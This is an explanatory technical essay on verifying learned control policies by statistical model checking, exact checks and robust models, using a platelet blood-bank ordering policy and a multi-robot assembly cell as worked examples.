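With those settings, a pass rules out a completion probability of 96% or less, with a 1% chance of error, but does not establish that the probability is at least 98%. A cell that completes 97% of its cycles would still pass about 3% of the time. Ruling out everything below 98% with the same confidence takes 228 runs without a failure, or about eight seconds of computing. If each of 20 tests has a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%.

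The 113 runs probably did not test the learned policy. The researchers describe verification as a step before learning, and PRISM's simulator picks at random wherever an MDP leaves a choice open, according to the tool's manual page *Statistical Model Checking*.

The 2,000 cycles run with Q-learning are better evidence about the learned scheduler. If a failure has probability p per run, n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, or 0.15% for 2,000 clean cycles. A cell running around the clock at 28 seconds per cycle completes about 3,060 cycles a day, so this evidence alone is compatible with four or five collisions a day.

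Even that bound requires a fixed policy, and this one may not have been fixed. Without interruptions, the Q-learning cycles took from 11.6 to 25.9 seconds. A fixed policy with fixed task times would take the same time in every cycle, so either the model contains some other randomness or the policy was still exploring. The argument that collisions will not occur therefore depends mainly on the controller, which removes dangerous assignments before the policy selects one, much as a shield does.

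### How many runs an estimate takes

A blood bank may want an estimate of its stockout probability instead of a yes or no. By Hoeffding's bound, the share of failures in k independent runs is within ε of the true probability, with a chance of error of at most α, if

k ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this gives 18,445 runs. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a model with a trillion states needs no more runs than one with ten, although each run may take longer. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

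Hoeffding's bound is also wasteful. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, show that two better intervals need only about 9,700 runs for the same guarantee. They call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as promised, and they found that many tools use unsound ones. The textbook interval for an observed share p̂,

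p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

shows what can go wrong. After 113 clean runs, p̂ is 1 and the interval has zero width, as if the runs had proved that the cell never fails. Budde and colleagues list PRISM's default intervals among those that rely on this kind of approximation. The sequential test is sound if the user treats the indifference region as the margin of error.

Averages are harder to estimate than probabilities, because one rare outcome with a very large value can dominate them. In an example from Budde and colleagues, an outcome with probability one in 1,000 accounts for the entire average. They simulated 500 runs at a time, and a standard 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. In most of the other cases, the rare outcome never occurred, so the estimated average was zero. A sound interval needs an upper limit on the total for a run. In the platelet model,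 the training penalty cannot exceed 100 a day, or 10,000 in 100 days. Using only that limit, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 184 million runs to estimate the average penalty to within one point.

### When sampling is worth it

For a single blood bank, simulation offers little advantage. Estimating Gross's 2.9% to within one percentage point would take 18,445 runs of 200 steps, containing about 1.3 million orders. Analysing the induced chain gave the exact figure and required querying the policy in 5,209 states. Simulation is more competitive if the hospital only needs to know whether the risk is below 5%. With an indifference region from 4% to 6% and a 1% chance of error, the sequential test would need roughly 530 runs on average.

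For three blood banks under one policy, the chain would have an estimated 700 million states and over a trillion transitions, but the number of simulated runs would stay the same. In a robot cell with 40 tasks, the record of which tasks are complete can take 2⁴⁰ values, or about a trillion. Wete and colleagues still needed less than a second per run for ten robots and 40 tasks.

| | Exact check of the induced chain | Statistical model checking |
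|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The policy's action in every reachable state, and all transition probabilities | Only the ability to run the policy in a simulator |
| Cost | Grows with the number of reachable states and transitions | Grows with the precision required and the length of a run |
| Strength of the verdict | A probability to numerical precision, which can be exactly 0 | An interval or a yes/no answer with a stated chance of error |
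| Counterexample | A set of runs whose total probability exceeds the limit | A recorded run that failed, if any did |

Simulation also works for policies that the query loop cannot handle. The scheduler can remember last week's demand, take continuous inputs or choose at random, and the simulator can be a program whose code only the supplier can read. Each run must start afresh, with the policy's memory reset, and the policy must not learn between runs. The result then holds for the simulated world, but it does not show how well that world matches the real one.

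*RoboBallet* (2025) trains a graph neural network to assign tasks and plan movements for several robots, and the policy works with robot positions and obstacles that were not in its training data. A tester could draw a new layout at random for each run and estimate the failure probability across layouts. Because that estimate is an average, a factory should repeat the test on its own layout before relying on it.

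### Failures too rare to simulate

Clean runs can support fairly demanding limits. Suppose a factory accepts at most one collision in ten years of continuous work, or about one in 11 million cycles. The 3/n rule then requires about 33 million clean cycles. Wete and colleagues report 0.037 seconds per run for the four-robot cell, so these would take two weeks on an ordinary PC. A limit of one failure in a billion cycles requires 3 billion clean runs, or about three and a half years. The runs are independent, so a thousand processors could finish in under two days, but the rule would no longer apply if even one run failed.

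Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making the failure more common in the simulator and then correcting for this. On the two-unit shelf, suppose the probability that two patients come on the same day is one in a million. The program raises this to one in 100 and counts each resulting shortage on the first day as 0.0001 of a shortage. The average is still correct, and shortages occur thousands of times more often in the simulation.

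This requires access to the simulator's probabilities and a good guess about what causes the failure. If late deliveries can also empty the shelf but the program raises only the demand, shortages from late deliveries remain as rare as before. A few thousand runs may contain none of these shortages, in which case the estimate will be too low and the results will give no sign of the error.

Importance splitting does not change the probabilities but divides the route to failure into stages. If one run in 100 reaches low stock, the program saves the low-stock states and restarts many copies from them. If one copy in 100 then runs out, the estimated probability is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. The simulator must be able to save and restore its complete state, including any memory in the policy, and failures must pass through the chosen stages. In the platelet model, about half the stockouts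 happen without stock first dropping below five units, so a stage at "below five" would not help find them.

Both methods can greatly reduce the computing needed, but their results depend on how well an engineer understands the ways the system fails. Marzari and colleagues still list rare events over long horizons as an open problem in verifying RL policies.

### Runs that have not finished yet

No number of failure-free runs can show that a failure is impossible, because the upper bound on its probability, 3/n, never reaches zero. Sampling alone therefore cannot establish the robot cell's strict requirements, which must hold with probability 1.

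Unbounded liveness also makes it hard to decide when to stop a run, because a cell that hasn't completed its cycle after 10,000 steps may be stuck or about to finish. By default, PRISM stops runs at that length and reports an error if it cannot yet evaluate the property. The longest of the 113 runs took 3,323 steps. These runs directly support the claim that the cell usually finishes one cycle within 10,000 steps, but they cannot show that it completes cycles forever. PRISM's simulator does not accept properties that require something to happen again and again.

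Sampling can establish more with extra facts about the model. A run in a finite chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and if that group contains no goal state, the run can no longer succeed. Budde and colleagues explain that a program can detect such groups statistically, given the smallest transition probability. But the program then has to store the states it has visited, which gives up the main advantage of simulation, and reserve part of the permitted error for the detection.

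The wait can also be impractically long. Suppose a model has five states, every transition has a probability of at least 0.05, and a run can always still reach the goal. These facts guarantee only that a run reaches the goal within any five steps with probability at least 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, so millions of steps without success would prove very little. Even this argument fails for an order backlog with no upper limit, because the chance of emptying it has no positive minimum. For both robots and orders, it is more practical to set a deadline and estimate how often the system meets it.

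### Searching for the worst policy

A company that retrains often might prefer a guarantee that covers every policy its software permits. It then needs to know how bad the worst of those policies can be. Simulations that choose randomly among the permitted actions, as PRISM's do, do not show this, because a random scheduler soon stops repeating a bad sequence of actions that a learned one may repeat every day.

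D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, describe a way to try many policies, which they call strategies, without storing a table of actions for each one. A single 32-bit number represents each policy. When a simulated run reaches a state with several available actions, the program combines that number with the state in a hash function, which scrambles them into a new number, and uses the result to pick an action. The same policy therefore always picks the same action in the same state. The program can simulate thousands of policies and keep those with the most extreme results.

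Random sampling works well on the two-unit shelf, where one of the six policies never orders anything and a random draw finds it one time in six. But suppose a disaster requires one particular order out of ten on each of 12 mornings. Only one policy in a trillion behaves that way, so a sample of 10,000 has about a one in 100 million chance of including it. The 32-bit numbers that identify the policies can also cover only about 4.3 billion of them, so this policy may not be available to sample.

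Running each policy more times would not help, because the problem is which policies the sample includes. D'Argenio and colleagues add that nobody can calculate the chance that the sample missed the best policy without essentially solving the original problem. They searched for the best trade-offs between several goals, but a search for the worst case has the same weakness.

In an experiment on a scheduling benchmark with 10.7 million states, exact checking took 15 minutes and sampling took 6 to 13 seconds. However, at its worst point the sampled result was off by a factor of 7 to 19, depending on the settings. On some other benchmarks the error was only a few percent. For one model with 3,460 states, exact checking took a tenth of a second, while sampling had not finished after ten minutes.

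A sample can still prove that a bad policy exists. If one of the sampled policies runs out of platelets in 30% of simulations, the worst case is at least about that bad, and the company knows its rules permit too much. If none does, the worst case remains unknown. A shield or an exact check of the full MDP is better for a guarantee that covers every policy.

Choosing the most extreme result also distorts the estimate. If 10,000 policies all have a true stockout risk of 5% and each is tested in 100 runs, a few will run out of stock in 14 or more of those runs by luck alone. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore re-evaluate the selected policies with new runs. A company that trains 50 networks and keeps the one with the fewest simulated stockouts should do the same, because its winning score probably understates its risk.

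## The blood bank again: when demand departs from the model

More simulated runs make an estimate more precise, and an exhaustive check removes sampling error, but neither corrects a model that leaves something out. The platelet study is an unusually clear example. Gross reports a minimum stockout probability of about 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in three billion, and the study's model is far too coarse to support that figure.

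### Demand above twenty units

The model cuts daily demand off at 20 units, which Gross acknowledges slightly distorts the tail of the distribution. For a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the dropped probability is

P(D > 20) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!, summed over k from 0 to 20.

On Wednesdays λ is 8, which gives about 9.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one Wednesday in 10,600. There are 14 Wednesdays in 100 days, so the chance that demand exceeds 20 on at least one of them is

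1 − (1 − 9.4 × 10⁻⁵)¹⁴ ≈ 0.13%.

That is about 4.2 million times the reported minimum. Adding the other days of the week brings it to about 0.15%.

A day of such demand need not cause a stockout, since a bank that starts Wednesday with 25 units can serve a demand of 22. Even a demand of 40 would not trigger the "empty" label if anything was on order. Nothing is on order at weekends, but demand is lower then. The dropped probability for 14 Sundays is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, still twice the reported minimum, although a bank that had stocked up on Friday could serve most of those Sundays too. The calculation therefore shows that the model leaves out events far more likely than one in three billion, but it does not give a corrected minimum. The reported 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ should not be taken as a fact about a real blood bank.

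The same cut-off hardly affects the learned policy's 2.9%. Like the cap on a queue, it can change a result by at most the probability of reaching it, which is about 0.15% over 100 days here, so the policy would still pass the 5% test.

An engineer could also avoid the cut-off by extending the list of demands to 30 and adding one category for "31 or more". The shelf never holds more than 30 units, so every demand in that category has the same effect on it.

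### Demand that drifts and clusters

That repair would leave larger assumptions in place. The model uses one average demand for each weekday, taken from one region of the Netherlands, and draws each day's demand independently of the day before. Every order arrives complete the next morning with five days of shelf life left, and the policy always sees the true stock. Gross warns that a policy verified on this model may not transfer to places with different demand.

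Average demand can change greatly at a single hospital. In *Reduction of Platelet Outdating and Shortage by Forecasting Demand With Statistical Learning*, Schilling, Rickmann and colleagues (2022) report that yearly platelet use at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, more than doubled, from 2,566 units in 2008 to 5,891 in 2018. Over the whole period, the hospital used an average of 11.5 units a day and 39 on its busiest day. If demand had followed a Poisson distribution with that constant average, a day of 39 or more would occur about once in 17 million years. Growth probably explains much of the discrepancy, since the daily average had reached 16 by 2018.

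*Demand forecasting for platelet usage* (Motamedi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) found that platelet demand in Hamilton, Ontario, had no stable long-run pattern before 2016, then declined until July 2017 and rose again afterwards. Demand was highest in July and lowest in May, and it fell on most public holidays. A model with only seven weekday averages can't represent these trends, monthly differences or holiday effects.

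The Poisson assumption may do less harm than it appears to. In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. The recorded variance was about 1.8 times the mean on Hamilton weekdays and about 3.2 times in Aachen, partly because of the growth. But each unit in the platelet model stands for four pools, so if the number of units is Poisson, the variance in the number of pools is four times the mean, a higher ratio than either hospital recorded. The scaling that kept the model small therefore left a margin for unusually busy days. Refining the model to single pools would remove that margin unless the engineer also chose a wider distribution.

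Nothing similar compensates for the assumption that days are independent. Schilling and colleagues cite earlier findings that platelet use is strongly autocorrelated, meaning that recent use helps predict today's. Clinical habits can also make one day's demand depend on another's. Motamedi and colleagues suggest that weekend demand is low partly because cancer patients receive platelets on Fridays to last them until Monday.

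Correlation in demand between days matters because several busy days in a row can use up stock that would last through any one of them. Suppose one day in 20 is very busy. If the days are independent, the chance that two given consecutive days are both very busy is one in 400. If half of all very busy days are followed by another, the chance is one in 40, even though average demand is the same.

### Supply that fails

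Blood services sometimes cannot deliver what hospitals order. On 27 July 2026, the American Red Cross (2026) declared the second national blood supply crisis in its history. Donations had fallen to a four-year summer low, and the Red Cross had begun limiting deliveries of type O blood to hospitals. The supply had dropped by nearly 25% in June, according to The Citizen's *DID YOU KNOW THAT THERE IS AN EMERGENCY BLOOD & PLATELET SHORTAGE?* (2026). These reports concern American blood supplies in general, so they do not show how often a Dutch platelet order fails.

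They do show that several things can go wrong at once. In summer 2026, heat and illness kept donors away while injuries raised hospital demand. WHEE's *Red Cross announces severe emergency blood shortage, calls on Americans to donate* describes an earlier winter shortage in which bad weather cancelled more than 400 blood drives during a flu season that also kept donors at home. A model that treated low supply and high demand as independent would greatly underestimate how often they occur together.

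Even rare delivery failures could create a greater stockout risk than the published figure. Suppose one order in 1,000 never arrives, and half of these failures leave the shelf empty. With about 71 orders in 100 days, the probability of a stockout from failed deliveries alone would be about 3.5%, compared with the published 2.9% for all causes. These failure rates are invented, but the platelet model's assumption that deliveries never fail is surely wrong.

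Model errors can also exaggerate a risk. The platelet model has no emergency orders, but in Hamilton about 14% of orders were urgent requests for same-day delivery. In Aachen, emergency units could arrive about two hours after the hospital ordered them. An empty shelf at nine in the morning may therefore harm nobody if the supplier has stock.

The age of delivered units matters too. Farrington, Alimam and colleagues (2024), in *Many happy returns*, simulated a London hospital blood bank with the remaining shelf lives recorded there, and then with those from an American hospital, where 30% of units arrived on the day they expired. Wastage rose from 0.91% to 3.39%. A similar change would invalidate the platelet model's assumption that every unit arrives with five days left. A rule change in September 2017 also raised the shelf life of platelets in Hamilton from five days to seven, which would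 have added two variables to the model's state.

The London study also found that 8% of the units the blood bank issued were never transfused. Most could go back into stock, but the platelet model does not include returns. Farrington and colleagues warn that a policy based only on transfused units could cause shortages, because wards request more than they use.

### A learned policy on a real year of demand

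Farrington, Utley and colleagues (2023) report the best available test on hospital data in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Managing Platelets in a Hospital Blood Bank*. They trained an ordering policy with PPO, the algorithm behind the Dutch policy, on two years of daily demand at University College London Hospital. They then tested it on demand from the following year, 2017. It had the lowest cost of the six policies compared, only 10% more than a policy given all future demand in advance. In a separate experiment with simulated Poisson demand, the gap was 8%.

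This result is encouraging, but the test of model error was mild. The researchers fitted the policy to the same hospital's recent demand. They used real data only for demand, while deliveries and record-keeping stayed simulated. Manganaris and colleagues, in their survey of robot policies, list poor performance outside the training setting among the well-known weaknesses of neural networks, but conditions in 2017 were probably not far outside that setting.

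Under this policy, the simulated hospital also ran short on 2.7% of days, or about ten days a year. If shortages were independent from day to day, the probability of at least one in 100 days would be about 94%. The hospital met each shortage with a rush order, so a shortage did not necessarily mean that a patient went without blood. But a policy can have close to the lowest possible cost and still far exceed a 5% limit on the probability of a shortage within 100 days.

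The hospital may not have needed a neural network either. In the simulated experiment, the researchers computed the optimal policy exactly, and it was a rule with only two numbers. When stock falls to one level, the hospital orders enough to raise it to another. PPO cost 0.3% more than this rule.

### Checking a range of models

The simplest response to an uncertain demand rate is to repeat the check with different rates, which engineers call a parameter sweep. Gross suggests using sweeps to prepare for seasonal changes or a pandemic but does not report any for the platelet policy. Sweeps should take little extra computation because changing the rate changes only the transition probabilities. Every demand from 0 to 20 has positive probability at any of the rates, so the reachable states stay the same and the policy's chosen actions can be reused.

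A sweep covers only the rates the engineer tries. Testing demand at 5% and 10% above normal does not prove the policy is safe at 7%, although it is good evidence if the risk rises smoothly. Varying all seven weekday averages separately, with ten values each, would take ten million checks.

An interval MDP replaces each uncertain probability with a range and covers every value in it at once. Volk and colleagues describe two ways to interpret the result. A "cooperative" analysis picks the values most favourable to the policy, and a "robust" analysis picks the least favourable. For a safety guarantee, the second is the one to use. With a fixed policy, the calculation of stockout risk becomes

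pₖ(s) = max Σ P(s, s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states and the maximum over all probabilities within the ranges that add up to 1. To find the maximum, the program first gives every next state its lowest permitted probability. It then distributes the remainder, starting with the most dangerous next state.

Small uncertainties in a model's probabilities can have large effects. Volk and colleagues analyse a children's game in which players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.6314. When the probability of each face can range from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of being exactly 1/6, the best strategy's winning probability falls to 0.4315 in the robust analysis and rises to 0.7961 in the cooperative one. A game takes 21 or 22 rounds on average, so the errors have many chances to add up. In this game,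 the die's probabilities matter much more than the player's strategy.

### How a wider range can rule out every policy

The two-unit medicine shelf shows the drawback of this protection. Suppose that the number of patients needing a unit each day is zero with probability 0.5, two with probability q, and one otherwise. The hospital requires the probability that the shelf is empty on one or more mornings within 30 days to be at most 5%.

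Policy A, which orders one unit whenever stock is below 2, is the best available policy here. At stock 1, the order guarantees that the next morning's stock is at least 1. At stock 2, two patients empty the shelf under any policy. After the first day, the stock is 2 on about half of all mornings, so the 30-day risk is roughly q × (1 + 29/2) = 15.5q. The exact formula is

risk = 1 − r³¹, where r = (1 + √(1 − 2q)) / 2.

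The risk rises with q, so the robust analysis uses the top of the range.

| What the hospital assumes about q | Worst 30-day risk under the best policy | Within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.2% | 3.1% | Yes |
| Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 4.6% | Yes |
| Between 0 and 0.5% | 7.5% | No |
| Between 0 and 0.82% | 12.0% | No |

If the true value is 0.2%, policy A is acceptable in every row, but the hospital can prove it only in the first two. With the wider ranges, no policy passes, and better training cannot help because policy A is already optimal.

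The hospital can either narrow the range for q or make room on the shelf for a third unit. The last row gives the range that a year of records would justify at 95% confidence if no day had brought two patients. But the top of the range has to be below about 0.33%, which would take roughly two and a half years without such a day. Adding a third unit is much quicker. If the pharmacist refills the shelf to three every day, it is never empty in the morning, whatever the value of q, as long as no more than two patients come in a day.

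Ranges can also be too pessimistic. In an interval version of the platelet model, the worst case could combine high Wednesday demand when stock is low with low Wednesday demand when stock is high, even though the hospital has only one true Wednesday average. A parametric model avoids this by using one symbol, such as λ, wherever that average appears. Volk and colleagues explain that Storm can check whether a requirement holds for every value of such a symbol in a given region. Storm can do this without writing out the exact formula for the result, which soon becomes unmanageable and was already very large for a 90-state version of the orchard game.

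### What two years of records can support

An engineer can derive the ranges from data by counting how often each level of demand occurred on each weekday, then putting a confidence interval around each frequency. The robust result applies to real demand if all the intervals contain the true probabilities and demand is stable and independent from day to day.

For a single blood bank, these ranges are very wide. The platelet model has 147 demand probabilities, one for each of 21 demand levels on seven weekdays, and two years of data contain only 104 Wednesdays. Hoeffding's bound, also used for simulated runs, gives each range a margin of about 20 percentage points when we require 95% confidence in all 147 at once. The most likely demand on a Wednesday has a probability of only 14%. Better statistical methods give narrower ranges, but they cannot add information about events that never occurred.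 If demand never exceeded 20 on those 104 Wednesdays, the data alone still allow a probability of up to 2.8% per Wednesday that it will, about 300 times the Poisson value. Lowering that limit to the Poisson value would take about 600 years of Wednesdays without demand above 20.

Assuming a Poisson distribution reduces the task to estimating seven averages, one for each day of the week. From 104 Wednesdays, an engineer could estimate an average of 8 to within about 0.54 units. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but the probability of extreme demand comes almost entirely from the Poisson assumption. Readers of the resulting guarantee need to know this, because its confidence level does not include the chance that the assumption is wrong.

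Collecting data for longer may not solve the problem, because the hospital may have changed since the older records were made. At Aachen's average growth rate of nearly 9% a year, an average demand of 8 would move outside the ±0.54 range in less than ten months. A blood bank therefore has to weigh the precision gained from a longer record against the risk that the older data no longer reflect current demand.

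### Checks under wrong stock counts

Records can be inaccurate as well as scarce. In Aachen, Schilling and colleagues found that staff had recorded many units sent to partner clinics as used in the hospital. They corrected what they could and excluded 305 records, less than 1% of the total. Such errors distort the demand model. A wrong count of current stock is a more immediate danger, because the policy may order nothing when the blood bank has almost run out.

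Gross notes that COOL-MC can test a policy under altered stock readings, which could represent counting errors or delayed database updates, but does not report such a test for platelets. The program would change the recorded stock by a permitted amount, query the policy with the altered record, and apply the resulting order to the true stock. If each of the five age classes can be wrong by one unit in either direction, a state has up to 3⁵ = 243 possible readings. The 5,209 states in the original chain would require at most about 1.3 million queries, though the new orders would lead to further states. Storm can then compute the highest stockout probability that any pattern of errors could cause.

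That worst case may be too pessimistic, because it allows the errors to change every day in the most harmful way. In practice, a missing unit usually stays missing until someone counts the shelf. An engineer can model this by including both the true stock and the recorded stock in the state. With a fixed policy, the result is still an ordinary Markov chain, though a larger one.

Finding the *best* policy under hidden errors is much harder. It requires a partially observable MDP, in which the policy cannot see the full state, and exact verification of such models is impossible in general. Volk and colleagues tried a version of the orchard game in which another player secretly steals fruit before the game starts. Without full information, the best winning probability fell only slightly, from 0.66574 to 0.65986. That result does not carry over to a blood bank, where a false count could persist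 through many orders.

### Monitors and slow changes

A blood bank can also test the model's assumptions while the policy is running. A monitor compares new data with the verified model and warns staff when the two differ. Some violations are easy to detect, such as a missed delivery, a unit that arrives with two days left instead of five, or a day when demand exceeds 20 units.

Small changes in demand take longer to detect than large ones. In the platelet model, weekly demand averages 36 units with a standard deviation of 6. If demand rises permanently by 10%, a single statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 18 weeks of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That is longer than the 100 days the published probability covers, so a full period could pass before staff learned that the figure was out of date. The same test would need about three weeks of data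 to detect a 25% rise.

A monitor should therefore supplement the ranges used in verification. If a policy has been proved acceptable for demand up to 25% above normal, staff have some time to respond to a 10% rise. They also need an agreed response to an alarm, such as ordering by hand until someone reruns the check with new rates. In a donor crisis, the alarm may come too late for either measure to help, because the supplier may already be rationing.

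### The dispute over world models

Researchers disagree about whether this approach can work for AI safety more broadly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, base assurance on three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the platelet study, the stock model, the PCTL formula and Storm fill these roles on a small scale. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build adequate world models.

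The blood bank partly supports Dickson. It is an easy case by the standards of that debate, because blood is counted in whole units, orders are placed once a day and there are years of earlier research to draw on. Yet its model still leaves out failed deliveries, returns and growth in demand. Data can narrow the range for an average, but two years of hospital records provide little evidence about the probability of a national donor crisis.

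It also supports a more modest version of the case for world models. Because the equations are public, a reader can find the cut-off at 20 units, calculate its effect and fix it. A policy tested only in a simulator depends on the same kind of assumptions, which may be much harder to find in the simulator's code. The disagreement is partly about how much a model has to cover. The proof for the three-unit shelf assumes only a limit of two patients a day and a delivery every evening, so it needs no demand probabilities. A hospital can check both assumptions every day but can't prove that either will hold the next day.
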